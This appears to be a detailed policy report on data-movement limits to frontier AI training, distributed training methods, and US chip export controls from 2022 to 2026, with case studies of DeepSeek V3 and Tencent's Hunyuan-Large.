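Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) made the most detailed of these forecasts in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. They estimated how large a training run could be if it had to finish in three months. Testing that directly would have taken millions of chips, so they wrote a simulator that finds the fastest combination of the four kinds of parallelism. Its results are optimistic because it assumes that no chip fails and that tokens spread evenly over the experts.

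Bandwidth sets the first limit. On servers of eight H100s, training runs become inefficient at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for an ordinary model and 7 × 10^28 for a mixture of experts. "Inefficient" means that the chips do less than 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain by itself. For an ordinary model, the older A100 had a slightly higher limit, 3 × 10^28, because the H100 server has three times the arithmetic speed but only twice the network speed.

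The second limit comes from latency, the minimum time that any exchange or calculation takes. A training run on D tokens in batches of b tokens has D/b steps, and the steps have to follow one another. In each step the text passes through all K layers forwards and backwards, with two multiplications per layer in each direction. If each of these takes at least time t, the whole run takes at least

(D/b) × 4K × t

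no matter how many chips there are. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set t at 9 microseconds, b at 4 million tokens and K at 100 layers, and used 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the results of Hoffmann and colleagues. The largest model that fits into three months then has about 430 trillion parameters and needs some 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Extra chips can't train a bigger one.

Both results depend on the square of the batch size, so a modest error in the assumed batch size changes them a great deal. The baseline assumes that the useful batch size grows with about the sixth root of compute. DeepSeek researchers had reported growth close to the cube root, which would raise the bandwidth limit to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered that rather optimistic. They described their simpler formulas as accurate to within a factor of ten or a hundred.

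With training compute growing 4.2-fold a year, they expected developers to reach the bandwidth limit in about three years, towards the end of 2027. That still looks plausible for the hardware they studied. Grok 4 used about one-fortieth of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives estimates of around 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and 2 × 10^28 for 2028, though these are one person's figures and the companies haven't disclosed the size of the runs. Planned construction is also consistent with the 2027 date. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be able to do more than 225 training runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so three months at that site would come to roughly 1.4 × 10^28.

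By then, though, few frontier developers will be training on servers of eight H100s.

### Larger groups of tightly linked chips

Chipmakers have responded by extending the fast links beyond the single server to the whole rack. When *Megatron-LM* (2019) introduced an early form of tensor parallelism, a server held sixteen chips with 300 GB/s between them, and all sixteen shared 100 GB/s to the outside. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 puts 72 chips into one rack and gives each 1,800 GB/s, counting both directions. Its successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, doubles that to 3,600 GB/s. The network between racks also doubled, from 800 to 1,600 gigabits per second for each chip, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Each Vera Rubin chip can therefore send 1,800 GB/s within its rack but only 200 GB/s to other racks.

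Nvidia is now bringing the new racks into full production and advertises that they can train a model with a quarter as many chips as the previous generation. Other companies have similar designs. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) list Amazon's Trainium 3 and AMD's Helios racks, and note that Google's TPUs worked at rack scale before Nvidia's chips did.

A developer can't efficiently cut a layer into 72 slices, one for each chip in a 72-chip rack. For a width of 12,288, the formula above gives about 520 FLOP per byte, much less than the chips need to stay busy. Racks help mixture-of-experts models more, because dozens of chips can hold different experts and exchange tokens without using the slower network. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation, linking any number of H100s at the speed available inside a server raised the efficient limit for an ordinary model twentyfold, to 4 × 10^29 FLOP,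 and racks achieve part of that gain.

But arithmetic speed is still growing faster than link speed. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, each Rubin chip does low-precision training arithmetic 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor, but its links are only twice as fast. The same imbalance kept the H100's limit from rising above the A100's. Even a developer who can buy the best hardware has to keep finding ways to send less data per calculation.

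### Training across distant sites

The slowest links are those between data centers, but developers have reasons to use them. A company may find it easier to get one gigawatt of power in each of ten places than ten gigawatts in one. Epoch AI points out that spreading training over more clusters is also one way to keep increasing compute once runs can't get any longer. Google has trained across clusters since its first Gemini model, which it trained at several sites, each with several clusters, according to *Multicluster training*.

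Ordinary data parallelism would be far too slow over a household connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at 60 megabits per second, averaging the gradients of a model as large as DeepSeek V3 would take eight days per batch, and the full training would take 5,000 years.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way around this in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments, without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their parameters since the last exchange and apply that average to the shared model as one large correction before starting again. Exchanging every 500 steps instead of every step cuts traffic 500-fold. Later versions sent the parameters in portions while training continued, and rounded the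 numbers to four bits.

All of these versions still made the sites wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes that wait. At each step, a central program collects one of 24 portions of the model from whichever sites are ready, and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. A site that breaks down catches up later. The Google team used this method to train a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. It averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 percent for ordinary training. When the team simulated the breakdowns expected among 1.2 million chips, the decoupled sites did useful work 88 percent of the time and the ordinary cluster 58 percent, again with nearly equal scores. The two methods also had matching results for ordinary models of up to 9 billion parameters and for small mixtures of experts.

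The team then trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing lines between data centers can provide. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training was more than twenty times faster than it would have been with conventional methods over the same lines. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

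Epoch AI is less sure that the method needs no extra compute. It cites tests in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to get the same model. By simple extrapolation, training across 10,000 sites would take six times as much. The Google results don't necessarily contradict this, because a 1.5-fold difference in compute changes benchmark scores so little that random variation could hide it. Even if Epoch AI is right, the extra compute is tolerable for training across a few large sites.

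Volunteers and small companies have taken related methods furthest over the public internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with suitable hardware could help train. Participants sent only the most important parts of each correction, in compressed form. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the compression method, found the 72-billion-parameter model competitive with Meta's Llama 2 for the amount of text it was trained on, about a trillion tokens. Training it took roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, but didn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because their organizers can't gather enough chips.

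These methods reduce traffic only between complete copies of a model. Each site still needs enough chips to hold the whole model, and internal links fast enough for tensor and expert parallelism. DiLoCo can help a developer combine several medium-sized clusters into one large run, but it doesn't help when the links inside a server are slow.

Splitting a single copy across slow links is harder but possible. Pluralis Research, a startup, compressed the numbers passing between pipeline stages up to a hundredfold and trained a model with 8 billion parameters. A larger attempt, Orion-100B, used 48 single A100s in five American data centers, connected by the ordinary internet. It reached about 65 percent of the speed of centralized training, according to *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, a report from the cryptocurrency news site TAO Daily. The hourly prices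 in the report imply that each copy of the model was spread over about sixteen chips. That speed is remarkable for such poor connections, if the figure is right. But 48 A100s at typical speeds would need more than 2,000 years to do as much computing as went into Grok 4, and nobody has tried the approach with tens of thousands of chips.

### A wall or a cost

At the scale of today's training runs, a developer with the cut link in the example needs at most 27 percent more chip time to train the same model, and can avoid much of that increase with better software. In the terms of the previous section, k is no more than 1.27. The developer can make up the loss by buying more chips, unless a cap on chips is already binding. In that case, the slower links reduce the compute available under the cap by up to a fifth.

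Slower links hold back larger runs more, and this effect grows faster with run size for the network between servers than for the links inside them. In the simplified formulas of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, the largest efficient run on H100 servers varies with the fourth power of the network's speed. Halving that speed would lower the limit sixteenfold, from 2 × 10^28 to about 10^27 FLOP, close to the estimated size of the largest runs of 2026. The formulas are too uncertain for the exact figure to be reliable, but a factor of sixteen is about two years of growth in run size at the recent pace, so a developer restricted to half-speed networks would reach the limit roughly two years sooner.

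More chips help even past that limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when bandwidth is the bottleneck, the output per chip falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips do about five times as much work. This is inefficient, but a government or a rich company could accept it. Only latency stops growth altogether, at about 40,000 times the compute of Grok 4 on their baseline assumptions. At fivefold growth a year, developers would need more than six years to reach that level.

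## Choosing which chip property to restrict: the US rules from 2022 to 2026

An export control needs a definition that a customs officer can check. The same processor can train a chatbot or forecast the weather, so BIS defines restricted chips by measurable properties rather than by use. Since 2022 it has tried various combinations of arithmetic speed, link speed, arithmetic speed per square millimeter of silicon, and memory speed. Nvidia twice responded with chips that fell just below the limits but were still good at much of the work BIS wanted to prevent.

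The rules measure arithmetic by total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100's peak of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers gives it a TPP of 15,832. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the product of speed and bit length is the same. A chipmaker therefore can't lower a chip's score by quoting its speed in a different number format.

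The table lists the main Nvidia chips discussed here. The interconnect figures are totals for both directions of Nvidia's own links between chips, and the A100 and A800 figures are for the 80-gigabyte versions. "Refused by default" refers to what the rules call a presumption of denial, which means the exporter may apply for a license but should expect to be turned down.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sale to China |
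|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Refused by default from October 2022; case by case from January 2026 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | No license needed until autumn 2023; refused by default since |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Same as A100 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Same as A800 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No license needed until April 2025; licenses available from August 2025 |
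| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Refused by default until January 2026; case by case since |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Refused by default |

### October 2022: fast arithmetic and fast links together

Under the first rule, a chip needed a license for China if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links that could carry at least 600 GB/s. Those thresholds almost exactly matched the specifications of the A100, then the standard chip for training large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), published less than two months before ChatGPT came out, justified the rule on military grounds, stating that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions and to run surveillance.

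The October 2022 rules tested both a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. This made some sense, because a large training run needs both, while a gaming card needs only fast arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released that month, has a total processing performance (TPP) above the 4,800 threshold but no fast links, so the rules did not restrict it.

A chipmaker can avoid a two-part test by falling below just one of its thresholds, and will pick the one that matters least to its customers. Nvidia chose link speed. It offered Chinese buyers the A800 from November 2022 and the H800 from March 2023, each with the full arithmetic performance of the original chip but with links reduced to 400 GB/s. Nvidia had to build the limit into the product because the link threshold applied to any chip that reached 600 GB/s or was "programmable" to do so, as quoted in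 Covington's *US imposes additional export controls restrictions on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing* (2022).

Links cut to that speed add at most 27 percent to the chip time a developer needs, by the estimate in the previous section, while the H800 did arithmetic three times as fast as the A100. In the spring of 2023, a Chinese company could therefore legally buy a far better training chip than the A100, on which BIS had based its limits six months earlier. The rule would also have allowed the next generation of chips, however fast their arithmetic, as long as their links stayed below 600 GB/s.

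According to the think tank IFP, Nvidia could sell the H800 to China for nearly seven months before BIS restricted the chip.

### October 2023: arithmetic alone, and arithmetic per square millimeter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then dropped the link test because, Export Compliance Daily reported, chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". BIS also simplified the calculation in response to complaints that the rules were too hard to apply. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which responds to 43 public comments, it denied that only a handful of experts could understand them.

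Since then a data center chip has needed a license if it meets either of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more

Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processing silicon in square millimeters. Without a limit on density, a designer could have split one large chip into four small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and mounted them side by side. The H100 has 814 square millimeters of silicon and a density of 19.4. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only about 3,960 but the same density, so it would still need a license.

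A second tier covers weaker chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, exporters only had to notify BIS for some chips just below the main limit, and there was an exemption for consumer products. BIS also extended the license requirement to more countries and made refusal the default for any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

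Going from "both" to "either" was an improvement, because a chipmaker now had to get below every limit at once. Nvidia did so with the H20 by taking the H100's large piece of silicon and disabling most of its arithmetic capacity. This left a TPP of 2,368 over 814 square millimeters, a density of 2.9. The H20 missed the second tier by 32 points of TPP on one condition and by about a tenth of the density threshold on the other. Nvidia restored the links to their full 900 GB/s, since the rule no longer covered them, and gave the chip more and faster memory than the H100 has.

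The H20 is a poor chip for training, with about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it can be better for inference. To produce one token for one user, a chip running a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. This takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds and an H20 17.5. The arithmetic, two operations per parameter, takes either chip less than half a millisecond. The H20 is therefore 19 percent faster in this example, entirely because it reads memory faster. IFP likewise puts its advantage at inference at 20 percent.

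That advantage shrinks as a chip serves more users at once, because it reads the parameters once for all of them but does separate arithmetic for each. In this example, with both chips at peak speed, the H100 becomes faster at about 44 users. Long texts, which reasoning models produce, shift the advantage back toward the H20, because the chip also has to reread stored results for all of each user's text so far.

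BIS had set its limits with training in mind. By 2025 developers were using inference to build models as well as to sell them. They ran existing models to generate training data, and in reinforcement learning they had a model write many attempts at each problem. IFP proposed restricting memory bandwidth too, or else restricting any data center chip that came with memory BIS would not let companies export separately.

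### Memory, machines and other people's factories

Limits on finished chips don't stop a Chinese company from making its own, so since October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also restricted equipment and assistance for Chinese chip plants, depending on what they make. American equipment needs a license if it is going to a plant that makes logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometer generation or later, or memory chips beyond certain densities. Americans also need a license to help such plants.

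In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to loose stacks of high-bandwidth memory that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimeter, a limit low enough to cover every type then in production. In the same package, BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and put 140 more companies on the Entity List.

The memory control came too late to have its full effect. According to IFP, the plan leaked nearly six months before the Bureau of Industry and Security put it into force, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth of memory. The bureau already knew of this risk. It had defended publishing the 2022 rule without warning by writing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on key equipment.

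The restriction on high-bandwidth memory also applied only to memory sold separately, so a Chinese company could still import 96 gigabytes of it inside every H20.

A third gap was that a TPP limit doesn't work if the manufacturer doesn't know, or doesn't ask, what it is making and for whom. Chinese companies can design processors and have a foreign manufacturer make them, and Huawei obtained processor silicon from TSMC through shell companies. Under the foundry due diligence rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, a manufacturer must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. The presumption doesn't apply if BIS trusts the designer, and the manufacturer can overcome it by showing, for example, that the chip has too few transistors. Morrison Foerster reports that in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways of overcoming the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent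 company is based.

### 2025: stopping the H20 by letter, and letting it go again

BIS eventually acted against the H20 using a part of the 2022 rule that covers how chips are used, rather than publishing a memory limit. Under that part, even a chip below all the thresholds needs a license if it is going into a Chinese "supercomputer", which the regulations define as a machine capable of at least 200 petaFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers (or 100 on 64-bit numbers) within 41,600 cubic feet.

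IFP calculated in spring 2025 that about 2,700 H20s would reach that limit. Three Chinese companies had ordered so many that they would have needed some 500 data centers to stay below it, and they were much more likely to build a few big ones. IFP also thought that Tencent and DeepSeek had probably broken the rule already, but it inferred this from the size of their models and how long they took to train, and had no direct evidence of the machines.

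In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the government said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from the sales. By then Chinese officials had begun to question the chip's security and to discourage companies from buying it.

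The H20 chip did not change between April and August, but it went from unrestricted to blocked to licensed for a fee, and none of those steps depended on a published technical threshold. That uncertainty also hurts a Chinese developer planning a cluster a year ahead, though a calculation of k doesn't include it.

### January 2026: a window for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an H100 with better memory and has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the details on January 15, 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

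BIS kept the 2023 thresholds and added a second, higher pair. If a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, officials review each application case by case. Chips that reach either limit still face a presumption of denial. The H200 qualifies easily for case-by-case review, and AMD's MI325X qualifies narrowly, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200 is well above both limits.

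Memory bandwidth is now a criterion for whole chips, but a chip with 20 percent more of it than the H20 still qualifies. The rules set no limit on interconnect bandwidth, although the applicant must report it and a laboratory must check the figure.

The new element was a limit on quantity. The total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale there. If American customers had received a million H200s, for instance, Nvidia could send China up to 500,000. The limit stops rising when American customers switch to newer chips.

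The policy also ends the tactic of designing chips specifically for China, which produced the H800 and the H20. It covers only chips that were already on the US market when BIS published it. It caps a chip's sales to China at half of its US sales, and a chip made only for China would have no US sales.

Most of the other conditions concern who else might want the chips or get to use them. The exporter has to certify that:

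- the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American customers
- the chips are not for military use, and no military or blacklisted user will reach them over a network
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment in the United States before it leaves
- if the buyer rents the chips out, nobody will pass the parameters of a model trained on them to an undisclosed user without permission

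Such promises are harder to verify than a chip's TPP. A laboratory can test the chip before it is exported, but once the chip is in a Chinese data center, BIS depends on what the exporter and the buyer report about its users.

The testing requirement also lets Washington collect money from the sales. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so the chips have to enter the country before they can go to China, and they incur a 25 percent tariff when they do. If the Chinese buyer pays the whole tariff, and servers are 60 percent of the cost of a data center as in the earlier example, k = 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.15, which is a small surcharge. The cap on numbers would constrain a licensed buyer much more than the tariff would.

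Oddly, the rules on H200s are stricter for Chinese companies' data centers abroad than for their data centers in China. Alibaba might get a license to install the chips in Hangzhou, but BIS would still presume denial for a site Alibaba owned in Singapore.

### Where sales stand

Permission to sell has not led to much trade. By late August 2026, Nvidia had shipped the first H200s to China but still expected no data center revenue there, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). But its licensed sales there reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, its interim chief executive told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

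AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the American government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The visible obstacle was Beijing, which had restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. It withheld approval for large shipments, and a large stock of the chips was waiting in Hong Kong.

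China's own import limits make it harder to measure the effect of US controls. If a Chinese developer lacks H200s in December 2026 because Beijing blocks their import, an analyst can't count the shortage as a direct effect of US rules. It might still be an indirect effect, since Beijing's wish for independence is partly a response to four years of US restrictions. But for chips that both the US license and the quantity cap would allow, China's limit is currently the tighter one.

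### November 2026: the customer instead of the chip

All these thresholds governed where chips could go, but left Chinese companies free to rent chips located abroad. BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

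The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said when announcing the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 that it was meant to bring the treatment of rented chips into line with that of shipped ones. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the text names the training of advanced models as the activity it aims to hinder. BIS requires a license to supply the chips but still doesn't treat renting them out as an export. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter needs a license for any data center in the world if it knows that the site will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, and it applies if a data center's use changes later, such as when one that has served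 only local customers takes on a Chinese customer.

How much computing power is that? TPP divided by bit length gives trillions of operations per second, so the answer doesn't depend on which chips are in the building. For 16-bit numbers,

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second.

This is the peak speed of about 760 H100s. If they run at 40 percent of it for 90 days, or 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, they perform

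0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17 × 7.8 × 10^6 = 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek's V3, the Chinese model that surprised many American policymakers around the start of 2025, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 760 rented H100s would do 70 percent of that in 90 days and all of it in a little over four months. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which would take five months on the same number of chips.

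Without a license, a data center can give its Chinese customers enough computing power to train a strong model of late 2024, but far too little for a frontier run. Matching the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4 at the allowed rate would take more than fifty years. All of a site's Chinese customers have to share the allowance.

A developer who trains with 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as many operations from the same TPP. One who wants to run models would choose H200s over H100s, since they have the same TPP and 43 percent more memory bandwidth. The control therefore neglects memory, as did the rules that made the H20 attractive, though the effect is smaller here. The H20 itself doesn't appear to count at all, because the control covers chips above the 2023 thresholds and Nvidia designed the H20 to be below them.

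The most obvious way around the limit is to rent at several sites. Ten data centers just below the limit would provide 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, about as much as training GPT-4 took, and methods like DiLoCo make it practical to train one model across them. BIS anticipated this and applies the threshold to "linked data centers" as a group, meaning facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Ten sites of one cloud company would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether a license would be needed if a developer rented from ten unrelated companies and connected the sites with its own software, because an exporter needs a license only if it knows about the use, and the ten companies might not know about one another. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main subjects of public comment, which is open until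 January 19, 2027.

An exemption for recommendation systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for viewers, creates a similar difficulty. Stan (2026) mentions online shops and social media companies as the beneficiaries in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Some of the largest Chinese buyers of computing power are companies of this kind, and the chips that rank videos can also train language models. Whether the exemption matters depends on how well the data center's operator can distinguish recommendation work from language model training.

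The same rule requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports on the deliveries. An American cloud company can therefore keep building data centers in Malaysia without a license for each delivery, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

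These five countries are what remains of a much larger plan. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled the parameters of the most capable unpublished models. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repeals most of it, including the control on model parameters, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

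None of this has cut off existing rentals yet. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Under the rule, those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a business that has to keep buying new Nvidia chips.

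## Testing whether restricted chips can still train strong models

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model trained on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia made with slower links between them to comply with the first US rule. DeepSeek put the cost at about $5.6 million, and people often cite that figure as evidence that weaker chips are good enough. To test this claim, an analyst has to find out which chips the developer used, how much compute it used, how much of the chips' capacity went into useful work, and how much engineering that took. The analyst also has to separate the final training run from the experiments before it, because developers tend to publish only the cost of the final run.

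The usual measure of useful work is model FLOP utilization:

utilization = (FLOP per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own staff, reports that V3 needs about 250 billion FLOP per token and that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. That comes to 385 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, or 39 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak. At that pace, the 14.8 trillion training tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had given nearly the same figure, 2.664 million chip-hours. These numbers are plausible for this hardware and don't require a larger, hidden cluster, though their agreement doesn't prove that the run happened as described.

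Low utilization alone is weak evidence that slow links held a developer back, because utilization also depends on the software and the design of the model. DeepSeek's true utilization was below 39 percent, since it did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, at which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. But developers with unrestricted chips also fall far short of the peak. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for pre-training on Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip, or about 470 trillion FLOP per second. Counted the same way, each H800 reached about 340 trillion, nearly three-quarters as much, with less than half the B300's peak speed.

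### How DeepSeek worked around the links

An H800 can send 200 GB/s to the other chips in its server, compared with 450 GB/s for an H100. DeepSeek got about 160 GB/s from its H800s in practice. For traffic between servers, each of DeepSeek's chips had a network card rated at 50 GB/s, the same as in a typical H100 server. So the US rule had slowed only the links inside the server, while V3's most troublesome traffic ran between servers.

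That traffic came from the model's design. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters in total. A typical layer has 256 experts to choose from, which DeepSeek spread over 64 chips in eight servers. The model sends each token to eight of these experts, which might all be on different servers.

DeepSeek changed the model to prevent this. For each token, the model scores every server by its two best-matching experts, then picks eight experts from the top four servers. The token crosses the network once for each server, and the receiving chip passes copies to other chips in that server over the faster internal links. A token now crosses the network at most four times, down from a maximum of eight.

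The internal links had spare capacity in this step. At 160 GB/s, they could forward a token to 3.2 experts in the time the network took to deliver it once, and a token that visits four servers needs only two experts in each. The network, which the rule had not restricted, therefore limited the speed of this step.

Even with the four-server limit, exchanging tokens took about as long as the arithmetic, so without further changes the chips would have spent roughly half their time waiting. DeepSeek's solution was a scheduling method called DualPipe, which splits the work on each piece of text into four parts: comparing the tokens with one another, sending them to their experts, doing the experts' arithmetic and bringing the results back. It then pairs a piece of text in the forward pass with another in the backward pass, so that the chips calculate for one while they send data for the other.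 DualPipe also feeds text into the pipeline from both ends, which shortens the idle time as the pipeline fills and empties. According to Zhao and colleagues, this kind of idling still took up about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step.

The 8-bit numbers speed up the arithmetic and halve the data sent to the experts for each token. The results are sent back as 16-bit numbers because they need more precision. However, an H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2 percent in a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale and moved the running total into more precise storage after every 128 products. When it trained two smaller models this way on about a trillion tokens each, their loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

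Finally, DeepSeek did not use tensor parallelism, which puts the heaviest traffic on a server's internal links. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided it because it was inefficient on the H800's slowed links. Developers use tensor parallelism largely to fit a model into memory, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. It recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, moved some data to the server's ordinary memory, and stored other values in fewer bits.

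Giving up tensor parallelism is the only one of these changes that responds directly to what Nvidia had cut. A developer with H100s and the same network would probably also have gained from the other three.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, the rent for one successful pass through training. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of this, extending the length of text the model can handle for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000.

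The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, methods and data. It gives no total for these, but one of them is easy to estimate. The larger of the two models in the 8-bit test resembled DeepSeek-V2, which needs 155 billion FLOP per token. If DeepSeek trained both an 8-bit and a 16-bit version on a trillion tokens, the comparison used about 8 percent as much compute as V3's whole pre-training. The figure also excludes salaries and the training of the DeepSeek-R1 model whose answers V3 learned from in post-training.

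The company also needed the cluster for longer than the 54 days of the final run. Renting 2,048 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour costs $36 million. A competitor that copied the published method might get close to $5.6 million, but one that had to invent the method would pay several times as much. The final run is therefore the right figure for estimating how much compute a model of this quality takes, while the total is the right figure for estimating the cost of remaining competitive.

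### Tencent and the H20

The H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so V3 can't show whether chips with weak arithmetic are good enough. The best-known evidence on that concerns Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese internet company Tencent released in November 2024. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that Tencent trained it on H20s, which Nvidia could then sell to China without a license. They conclude that controls based on hardware thresholds are unreliable, and use the word "futility" in their subtitle.

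Part of their evidence comes from the training scripts that Tencent published, which let them eliminate chips one group at a time:

- The scripts use a communication library that works only with Nvidia's chips, so Tencent did not use AMD's.
- They use a 16-bit number format that Nvidia first supported in the A100's generation, so the chips were no older than that.
- They let chips read one another's memory directly across the network. Nvidia reserves this feature for data center chips, which excludes gaming cards.

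That leaves a few modern data center chips, including the A100, the H100 and the H20, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the code can't narrow the choice further. The evidence for the H20 is Tencent's own statement in the model's documentation. Tencent had some reason to name a chip it could legally buy, but a few months earlier it had named the restricted A100 in an image model's documentation, so it didn't routinely hide its use of restricted chips. The statement is credible, though nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

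*Whack-a-Chip* does not give the number of chips, the hours they ran or their utilization. Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion parameters per token, and Tencent says it trained the model on 7 trillion tokens, so the run took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At an assumed 40 percent utilization, finishing in 90 days would take about 700 H100s or 4,700 H20s. That many H20s in one place would exceed IFP's estimated supercomputer threshold of about 2,700, which is consistent with its suspicion that Tencent had broken the rule on use.

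If Tencent's statement is true, a developer with enough H20s can train a model that needs two-thirds as much compute as V3. Gupta and colleagues credit the H20 with three-quarters of the H100's performance, which makes this look easier than it was. In the arithmetic that dominates training, the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's performance. They also list software methods that get more out of weak hardware, such as mixtures of experts and shorter number formats. Those methods work on an H100 too, so they raise both countries' output without narrowing the relative gap.

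One of their proposals is for the US government itself to train models on restricted hardware, which would supply the missing numbers on how far a rival could get with it.

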